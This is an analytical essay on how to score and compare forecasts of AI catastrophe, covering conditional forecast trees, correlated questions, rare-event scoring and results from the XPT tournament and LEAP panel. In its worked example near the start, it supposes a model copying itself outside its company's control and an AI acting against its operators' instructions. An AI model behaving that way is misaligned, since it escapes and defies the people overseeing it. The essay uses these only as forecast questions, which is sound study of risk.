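A conditional forecast gets a score only if its condition comes true. Metaculus offers conditional questions as "conditional pairs", in which people forecast a "child" question twice, once for each possible answer to a "parent" question. When the parent resolves, Metaculus voids the forecast for the answer that did not occur.

This happens to most of the numbers in a conditional tree. In the earlier example, c was the event that an AI company reports by the end of 2028 that one of its models has copied itself outside the company's control. Let d be the event that an AI system acting against its operators' instructions causes at least a billion dollars of damage by the end of 2030. Forecaster A, whose P(U) is 20%, might fill in the tree like this.

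| Forecast | A's number | When someone can score it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P(c) | 50% | End of 2028 |
| P(d), if c happens | 40% | End of 2030, but only if c happened |
| P(d), if c does not happen | 10% | End of 2030, but only if c did not happen |
| P(U), if both happen | 45% | Never in time |
| P(U), if c happens and d does not | 20% | Never in time |
| P(U), if d happens and c does not | 28% | Never in time |
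| P(U), if neither happens | 8% | Never in time |

Suppose that c happens and d doesn't. A scores ln 0.5 on c and ln 0.6 on d, for a total of −1.20. This equals ln 0.30, the logarithmic score for the 30% chance she gave to this whole path. Her 10% is void, and so are three of her four numbers for U, which were conditional on combinations of outcomes that didn't happen. The remaining one, 20%, can't be scored until 2100.

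By 2030, then, A has a score for two of her seven numbers. The share is smaller in larger trees. A full tree with four yes-or-no questions contains 31 numbers, of which four get a score. A sceptic who gives c a 1% chance expects her forecasts for what would follow c to be void 99 times out of 100. She therefore has very little reason to work hard on them, even though a proper scoring rule still gives her no reason to lie about them.

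c is informative about d because A gives d different probabilities, 40% and 10%, depending on how c turns out. We will see only one of those outcomes, so she might be right about that branch and badly wrong about the other.

Researchers can get round this in a simulated world because they can run it again. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models reports on paused computer games and simulated epidemics, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world 1,000 times from the pause, usually with different random numbers, to find out how likely each event was. In a strategy game resembling Civilization, they also told the models one fact about the future and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact made a noticeable difference, the models revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change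 so badly that, over all the questions, the revised forecasts were on average no better than the originals. If people are like this too, the direction of the change in a conditional forecast about AI deserves more trust than its size, but value of information depends on the size.

### How many questions it takes

Metaculus published a simulation in which a perfect forecaster, who reports the true probability of every event, competes with someone who makes random errors. If the errors average 6.5 percentage points, the worse forecaster wins a tournament of 50 questions about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, which is a lot for a tournament, a standard statistical test detects even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. FutureSearch estimates that it takes more than a thousand hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

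These figures are for forecasters who mostly agree. It takes far fewer questions to judge between forecasters who disagree strongly. If A says 50% and B says 10% on every question, it takes on average about six independent answers to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of A if A is right, or about eight to reach 20 to 1 in favour of B if B is right. A short list of questions on which worried experts and sceptics are far apart could be more useful than a thousand on which they differ by a few points.

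The difficulty is the word "independent". Faster progress in AI than most people expected would affect benchmark scores, company revenues, spending on computer chips and perhaps the number of accidents. Someone who expected fast progress would do well on all of these questions, having been right about one thing. To see how much this matters, let r be the correlation between A's lead over B on one question and her lead on another. If r is the same for every pair, n questions are worth only

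n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, in the sense that an average over them is just as uncertain. With 38 questions and r = 0.3, this is 38/12.1, or about three. (The 0.3 is an illustration, not a measurement.)

| Correlation r | 38 questions are worth | 1,000 questions are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 38 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The total can't exceed 1/r, however many questions we add. At r = 0.3 the limit is 3.3, which is below the six or eight that A and B need. They need questions that depend on something other than AI progress, such as how governments react to an accident or whether safeguards hold up under attack.

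Paleka and colleagues show how correlation between questions also rewards the wrong forecasters. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides whether AI progress is fast or slow. Each event on a list has a two-thirds chance of happening if progress is fast and a one-third chance if it is slow. A careful forecaster who doesn't know the result says 50% every time. One gambler assumes fast progress and always says two-thirds, while another assumes slow progress and always says one-third. With enough questions, the careful forecaster's average logarithmic score will be about −0.69, the correct gambler's about −0.64, and the other gambler's about −0.87. One of the gamblers will therefore almost always win, although each gambler's expected score is worse than the careful forecaster's.

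Some people do this on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted arranging his answers to maximise his chance of winning. But a worried expert or a sceptic can end up in the same position sincerely, by being sure which way the coin fell.

With 38 questions and fast progress, the lucky gambler's expected lead is about 2.15. If we treat the questions as independent, that is a Bayes factor of nearly 9. But the careful forecaster knew about the coin and gave a 50% chance to the world in which most of these events happen. Her probability for the whole pattern of answers is therefore at least half the gambler's, so the correct Bayes factor is at most 2. The 38 questions provide no more evidence for choosing between the two forecasters than a single toss of the coin would, even though the correlation between any two events is only 0.11.

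One remedy is to let people revise their forecasts as answers arrive, or to ask for conditional forecasts as in the tree. The careful forecaster would then move toward two-thirds after the first several answers, and her scores would add up to the score for the whole pattern. That makes the Bayes factor correct, but a forecaster could still score well because of one lucky guess about AI progress. To distinguish skill from luck, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing people over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each, so that no single surprise affects every test. For questions about AI, this would take years, but much less time than waiting until 2100.

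### Tiny probabilities

Sceptics usually put P(U) well below 1%, so it would be useful to know whether a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology) that track records can't show this. Someone could be slightly better than everyone else at ordinary questions and still overestimate rare events a thousandfold, and no scoring rule would reveal it.

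They support this with a thought experiment in which the true probabilities of a large number of events are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecaster F knows and reports every probability. Forecaster G knows them too, but never reports less than 1%. They conclude that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

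The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast "two different sets of events". Most of the difference between their scores then comes from luck on everyday questions, where they are equally good. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, while F's average advantage is of the order of 0.01² under the logarithmic score and 0.01³ under the Brier score. (They leave out constant factors. With those included, the logarithmic figure is about two billion and the Brier figure about two trillion.)

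A sensible organiser would give F and G the same questions. On every event with a true probability of 1% or more, they then say the same thing and their scores cancel out exactly. Only the events below 1% are left. Let p be the true probability of such an event and ε be G's minimum, 0.01. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G. If it does, F loses ln(ε/p). Averaged over all the questions, including those where they tie, this gives

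average lead of F per question ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

variance of that lead ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

F has a 95% chance of being ahead once her expected total lead is 1.645 times its standard deviation. The number of questions that requires is

N ≈ 1.645² × variance / (average lead)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

For the Brier score on its 0-to-1 scale, the average lead is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 8.1/ε², or about 81,000. Either rule therefore requires roughly 100,000 questions. Giving both forecasters the same questions makes the required number about a thousand times smaller than the published logarithmic figure and about ten million times smaller than the published Brier figure.

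Only about 1% of those questions, roughly a thousand, are about events with a probability below 1%, and an organiser could leave out the rest. But F expects only about five of the thousand events to happen, while G's forecasts imply about ten. The whole comparison depends on those few events, and the calculation is approximate because the normal distribution behind the 1.645 fits such small counts poorly. Asking a thousand independent questions about rare events is still impractical. The four IARPA tournaments together had about 500 questions of all kinds, and with a correlation of just 0.01 between questions, no number of them gives more information than a hundred independent ones.

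Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about the practical conclusion, but "empirically undetectable" is too strong for the gross errors they have in mind. In one of their examples, one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. If the two disagreed this much about a series of independent risks, each risk that did not occur would favour the lower forecast by a factor of 1.01, and 300 of them would favour it by 20 to 1. An error of a factor of ten thousand is easier to detect than a forecast of 1% when the truth is 0.5%.

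Mistakes in resolving questions could distort the scores in even an otherwise perfect tournament. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if 1% of resolutions are wrong at random, and true probabilities are spread evenly, an honest forecaster can improve her logarithmic score by never forecasting below about 2% or above 98%. In the same model, we should expect G to beat F if more than about one resolution in 400 is wrong, or one in 300 under the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one automated method of resolving questions. People may make fewer mistakes about events that plainly didn't happen, but they would have to be very careful for F, who has perfect knowledge, to score better than G.

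Average Brier scores are also a problem because skill at forecasting rare events hardly affects them. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Someone who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions averages 0.125 (again on the 0-to-1 scale). Someone with no special knowledge of the rare events who is moderately good at the other questions gets a better score, about 0.10. A tournament on AI risk should therefore report the scores for rare events separately.

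### The cost of being too low

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives too low a probability to something that then happens can lose heavily. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 1%, the first gains 0.009 relative to the second each time the event fails to happen. If it happens once, she loses 2.3 relative to the second, which cancels the gains from about 250 uneventful questions. In a short tournament, she will usually finish slightly ahead and occasionally far behind, whichever forecast was right.

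Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who has only a rough range in mind should report the average of that range. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote, but they infer that she should rationally report the upper end, which isn't quite right. For tiny probabilities, though, the average can be far above the middle. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%, her best report is about 3.4%, although her middle estimate is 0.1%. Two people with the same middle estimate can therefore honestly report very different values of P(U), only because one of them is less sure. Asking for their ranges as well would reveal this. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes a way to score such ranges, which requires the decision-maker and the forecaster to exchange information first.

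Another way to avoid the problem is to ask fewer questions about rare events. One forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* finds forecasts of quantities in the middle of their range more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. A forecast of how many serious AI incidents will occur next year gets an informative score every year. But it doesn't directly test whether a forecaster can tell 0.1% from 1%, and much of the argument about P(U) is over that difference.

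Simulated worlds can test that directly, because researchers can replay them to find the true probability instead of waiting for the rare event. Lee and colleagues asked their 24 models 940 questions about unlikely events in a city-building game, such as disasters. The events had a true probability of 1.5% on average. Every model overestimated them, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%, and would have scored better by forecasting 5% every time. The more capable models overestimated less.

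Some of that overestimation comes from how Lee and colleagues chose the questions. They picked events whose true probability was at most 5%, and a forecaster who can't tell which events those are will rate them too high on average. They also ran the models at the lowest reasoning settings available, with 50 questions in a single prompt. They found that the size of the error depended on how they asked the questions.

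The same test would work on people. In 2017, IARPA proposed scoring human forecasters on reruns of a simulated world, using reports from games of Civilization. With a few hundred such questions, we could learn within days whether someone whose P(U) is 20% also gives 20% to disasters that strike a simulated city once in a hundred replays, and whether someone at 0.12% tends to dismiss disasters that strike it once in twenty.

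## What tournaments and expert panels have found

Researchers need short-term and long-term forecasts from the same people to learn whether accurate forecasters fear AI more or less than inaccurate ones. The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had resolved.

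### The 2022 tournament

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (One of the institute's own posts gives these numbers the other way round, but the organisers' breakdown of the experts adds up to 80: 32 in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate.)

Participants in the tournament first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what another team had written. A prize for correctly forecasting extinction would be worthless. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that the organisers instead gave most of the prize money for persuading others, forecasting nearer events such as a small pandemic, and correctly guessing what other participants would forecast.

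In the tournament, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction was one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows the median forecasts. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from the tournament's paper.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
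| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% | 8 |

(People sometimes quote the middle row as if it were about AI. Ezra Karger, who led the study, did so himself when talking to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.)

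The groups' forecasts were much closer where history offers a guide. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used past plagues to estimate a 20% chance of a natural pandemic on the scale of a catastrophe by 2100, before allowing for modern medicine. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and Alexander thought both were reasonable. The groups also largely agreed about global warming. Their forecasts diverged on events that have never happened, and nobody can score those forecasts.

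After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. The median superforecaster's P(U) then rose from 0.38% to 1%. A consistent forecaster who gave both numbers could put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 38%, because P(U|c) can't exceed P(U)/P(c), but two group medians don't have to be consistent in this way. The 1% is still only a third of what the AI experts gave without that assumption. On a logarithmic scale, doubts about whether AGI will arrive by 2070 could explain at most about half of the gap between the groups, and less if the experts' P(U) would also rise under the same assumption.

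Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for persuasion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the effort was spread too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many other superforecasters suspected that the recent progress was hype, and he had no good answer ready. Other participants recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working for months and was running out of energy. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most still hadn't changed their forecasts.

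People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement may therefore be about how fragile the world is, which would make the disagreement harder to settle by asking about AI alone.

### Who the experts were

The 3% is a median from at most 32 AI experts, who were not a random sample of the field. The organisers wrote to university departments and AI companies, and advertised on blogs, Twitter and the Effective Altruism Forum. In the forum notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, they asked applicants about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes these risks very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working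 on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the people he met, though he met only a fraction of the participants. A participant from the other side complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface knowledge of the subject. Neither complaint is strong evidence, but together they are a reason not to treat the 3% as the opinion of the people who build AI systems.

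Many of the experts also left before the end. According to a footnote in the journal version of the study, quoted in *Deep Analysis*, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages, which means that 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out. One reader of the results suggested that spending months debating catastrophe with strangers is more unusual for a professor than for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed may be unusually open to strange ideas. If so, experts in general would be less worried than those who finished the tournament. Nobody has tested this, though a personality questionnaire would have been an easy way to start.

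The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and a second review a few days later. *Deep Analysis*, which the AI model Claude wrote for the Unjournal and nobody has verified, lists the reviewers' criticisms. They wanted training for the participants, more attention to dropouts and better treatment of rare events. They also worried that participants might have anchored on earlier forecasts that the organisers displayed, and that the confidence intervals didn't capture the uncertainty properly.

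An interval around the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% shows how precisely the tournament measured superforecasters' opinions. It could be very narrow even if every one of them was deeply unsure or wrong.

After the first stage, the XPT let participants see who was saying what, whereas participants in the Delphi method, an older way of pooling expert opinion, revise their forecasts anonymously. In the journal version, the XPT's organisers say they now think that revealing identities may have been a mistake, because people find it easier to change their minds in private.

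These problems affect how well the medians represent the views of experts in general. They matter less for comparing accurate and inaccurate participants within the tournament, although dropouts leave fewer people to compare.

### Agreement about the near future

The organisers compared the participants most worried about AI with those least worried and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. The experts and superforecasters also gave very similar forecasts of how AI would do on three benchmarks by 2030.

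The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when feedback is less likely to embarrass them. They point out that the forecasters most worried about AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses humans, and who doesn't expect that for decades, should show the same pattern of ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. To tell the two explanations apart, the organisers would need to know whether these forecasters also make extreme long-run forecasts on subjects where they have no theory to defend.

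AI experts and other participants didn't fully agree. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the experts expected certain abilities somewhat earlier and thought very large economic growth was more likely. Two groups with similar medians can also give very different probabilities to unusually fast progress, and progress on the benchmarks was unusually fast.

### What had happened by mid-2025

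In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published scores for the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. (Each date in a question apparently counts separately toward the 172.) The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

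The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, which individuals had failed to do, but they didn't beat a simple extension of the trend. A median helps when people's errors are in different directions, so it can't help much when nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

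Experts and superforecasters may have come out level because their errors offset each other. On clean energy, everyone was too optimistic and the experts more so:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

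Everyone underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more than the others. Expecting technology to change slowly would have improved a forecaster's score on hydrogen and worsened it on AI. The groups could therefore be nearly tied in overall accuracy and still differ widely on each subject, and their differences on AI matter most for P(U).

### How much the missing correlation could hide

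The institute also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-run views to believe.

That is a fair reading, but the data can't establish that accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same views about AI risk. With n people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the correlation is at least about 2.8/√n. For 169 people, this is about 0.22.

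This assumes that the scores measure skill perfectly, which they don't. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting differences in skill instead of luck. Luck dilutes the correlation, so the smallest true correlation between skill and risk estimates that the study would probably detect is

2.8 / √(n × reliability)

As far as the institute's summary shows, nobody has published the reliability of the XPT scores. The table therefore uses several assumed values for it, both for all 169 participants and for the 111 who finished.

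| Reliability of the accuracy score | 169 people | 111 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no luck at all) | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

A reliability of 0.3 would not be surprising for 38 questions, many of whose outcomes rise and fall together. At that reliability, the study would have had about a 57% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with all 169 people, and about 41% with the 111 who finished.

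Even a correlation of 0.3 could matter a great deal here because risk estimates are so spread out. If one standard deviation in P(U) is a factor of ten, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the typical P(U) in the most skilled quarter of participants differs from that in the least skilled quarter by a factor of nearly six. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster differ by a factor of eight. The study could therefore have missed a difference, in either direction, almost as large as the one people have been arguing about.

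The result is evidence against a very strong relationship, because with 169 people and a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of 0.6 would almost certainly have shown up.

Other features of the tournament make a relationship harder to find. Most participants were selected for their proven accuracy, which narrows the range of skill and so weakens correlations. The risk estimates were also noisy. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants would be less affected, which is likely, but even a much smaller effect would still be large. Only a handful of the 38 questions were about AI. If a general expectation of slow change made forecasts more accurate on hydrogen but less accurate on AI,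 the two effects on the correlation could have cancelled out.

Some people with excellent forecasting records are more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. A reader of the institute's announcement cited the forecasting group Samotsvety, among others, but acknowledged that this was a tiny and biased sample. Even so, these examples show that accurate forecasters don't all think AI is safe.

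### Four surprises in AI

The groups differed more clearly on the AI questions than in their overall scores. Three of the four questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

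| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor for the experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the Bayes factors:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

That would be strong evidence that the experts were better judges of AI progress. But if the four results were independent, both groups forecast them poorly. The experts would have given all four together a probability of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Someone who had said 60% every time would have beaten the experts by 65 to 1, the same margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters.

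More plausibly, the four results were largely one surprise, which was that language models improved much faster than most people in 2022 expected. If they were entirely one surprise, the evidence is worth about as much as a typical row of the table, or about 3 to 1. If instead any AI good enough for Olympiad gold was bound to do this well on the other tests, the chance of all four results equals the chance of the gold medal, and the ratio is 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between 3 and 65 to 1, and probably nearer to 3. A correlation of 0.3 between the four questions would make them count as about two, which gives roughly 9 to 1.

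Even if the questions were independent, 65 would probably be too high. A benchmark score can take many values, so each probability in the table must be for a range, presumably the score AI reached or higher. A proper comparison would use the probability each group put close to the actual score. If both groups' forecasts were bell-shaped and equally wide, the three benchmark factors would shrink to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4, and the total to about 21.

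The superforecasters also seem to have underestimated spending on training. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million. Less than a year after the tournament, Astral Codex Ten reported a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. This was part of the same surprise as the models' rapid improvement, which was partly due to heavier spending.

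None of these results tests forecasts of what would happen to people if AI advanced quickly. The superforecasters could have been wrong about MMLU and still be right that capable AI is very unlikely to kill everyone. They said that learning AGI will exist by 2070 would raise their median forecast to 1%, and a few benchmark results are much weaker evidence than that.

The choice between 3 to 1 and 65 to 1 may also hardly matter to someone blending the two groups' forecasts. Equal trust in 3% and 0.38% gives a blend of 1.7%. If skill carried over fully to U, odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the more worried group would raise the blend to 2.3%, and odds of 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%. Most of the equal-trust blend already comes from the larger forecast, so evidence for the more worried group can't even double it. Evidence for the less worried group could change it by a larger factor, since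 odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters would cut it to 0.42%, about a quarter of its size.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. Like the earlier question about Joe Carlsmith, this one depends on one philosopher's judgment.

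### A panel that keeps asking

The institute's next large project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people about once a month for three years, so it can show how people respond to news, unlike a tournament that asks its questions once. It began in June 2025 and published its first results that November. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

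An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the closest to reality. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress. This was a mistake because a forecaster who is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030 should answer 25%, even if she is also certain that the majority will choose something else. After criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*. The post that started the discussion, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, also objected that respondents had to pick one of the three scenarios and couldn't reject them all.

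The institute doesn't appear to have published accuracy scores for LEAP yet, and some of its questions are poor tests of whether forecasters got the timing right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a 60% forecast that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Two people who both say 60% get the same score, even if one expects a solution in 2026 and the other in 2039. Asking for probabilities by several dates would distinguish their forecasts.

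Forecasts for a single year avoid this problem, and some have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in another survey were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Judging from the reasons they gave, forecasters guessed too low partly because they considered how hard the test seemed instead of extending the existing trend. In the XPT, extending a simple trend line avoided the same mistake.

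### The 2026 timelines

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey and asked several new ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

The repeated question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups by about half. Individually, 74% of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% went up by more than a level and 11% went down by more than a level.

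LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Respondents forecast when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

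The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that it arrives this century, and they give a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than the 50% people may quote. If AGI does arrive this century, the experts give a 75% chance that it comes before 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

LEAP's most testable forecasts used an estimate by the evaluator METR of the longest software tasks, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. That estimate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On May 8, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's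 forecast and covered most of the increase the other two groups expected.

By late 2026, leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This doesn't resolve the question, because "often" may mean less than 80% of the time, but the forecasts of about three and a half hours look much too low.

The longer forecasts look doubtful as well. The median expert gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, which would take the figure past eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For it to reach eight hours only in 2030, progress would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, or may have answered the two questions without comparing them. The superforecasters'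 answers are much more consistent with each other.

It is less clear what the year's progress means for the AGI forecasts. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI can't do is enough to delay AGI, however well AI does at mathematics and programming. Forecasters seem to react to each year's news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individual forecasters and found that only one of them moved their AGI forecast earlier during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If a group's forecasts move together in one direction and then the other, its members are probably reacting to the same few events, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

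In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower progress in AI than experts did. LEAP's superforecasters, who are a different sample, expect AGI and AI that can do eight-hour tasks slightly sooner than its experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes LEAP's ninth survey, which asked the panel about catastrophes that AI might cause, including one that kills more than 10% of humanity. If the two groups disagree on that question, different expectations about the speed of AI progress can no longer explain much of the gap.

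## Checking consistency, updating and predictions of other forecasters

Most of the questions in these tournaments and panels won't resolve for years, but organisers can check a forecaster's reasoning in the meantime. They can test whether she changes her mind in the way she said she would, whether she changes it no more than the news justifies, and whether she knows what other forecasters think. Failing any of these tests is a bad sign, but passing all three doesn't show that her P(U) is right, since forecasters at 20% and 0.12% could both pass.

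### Keeping one's word

A conditional forecast states in advance how a forecaster expects to update. The sceptic in the value-of-information example put P(U) at 1% and gave c a 20% chance. She said she would go to 3.37% if c happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. To test her, an organiser records those numbers, waits for c to resolve and asks for P(U) again. If c happens and she now says 1.2%, she has updated much less than she said she would.

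She had said she would multiply her odds of catastrophe by about 3.5 if c happened, but she multiplied them by only 1.2. This could have an innocent explanation. Good news, such as a breakthrough in alignment, may have arrived since her forecast, though it would have to cut her odds by a factor of 2.9. Or c may have happened in a harmless form that she hadn't pictured but that met the resolution criteria. She may also have thought harder and found a mistake in her original 3.37%. Correcting it is to her credit, but it means that her conditional forecasts weren't worth much when she gave them.

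Other explanations are more damaging to her credibility. She may have made up the 3.37% to fill in a survey. She may be explaining c away because she doesn't like what it implies, in which case she would probably do the same with the next warning. Or she may have said 1% to show which side she is on, rather than as a forecast.

Asking her which explanation is true won't settle it, because people are good at finding innocent explanations for themselves. A comparison group of forecasters who said beforehand that c had no bearing on U can help, since any change in their P(U) must come from other news. If they also started at 1% and have since fallen to 0.35%, the other news was good enough to account for the sceptic's 1.2%, and she has updated as she said she would. If they are still at 1%, she probably hasn't. Asking her for P(U|c) every few months also helps. If she had already lowered it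 to 1.3% the month before c happened, her update was consistent with her latest answer but not with her original one.

Even a perfectly consistent forecaster will usually miss her promised update by a little, because other things happen besides c. But she should sometimes update more than she promised and sometimes less. A forecaster who repeatedly updates less, on events that have little to do with each other, is overstating how open she is to evidence.

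The sceptic should also update if c doesn't happen, which is easier to forget. There is an 80% chance of this, and her P(U) should then fall to 0.41%. She should lower it gradually as the deadline approaches. If c was equally likely to arrive at any time, and half the period has passed without it, the chance that it will still happen has fallen from 20% to about 11%, so her P(U) should be about 0.72%. No event will prompt this change, so a forecaster who reacts only to events will end up with an estimate that is too high.

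Some of Rosenberg and colleagues' worried participants misjudged how much political news would affect them, so forecasters probably often fail to update as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues can't check this in their own participants until 2030, and for now the best evidence comes from forecasts about a different risk.

### Forecasts of biological risk

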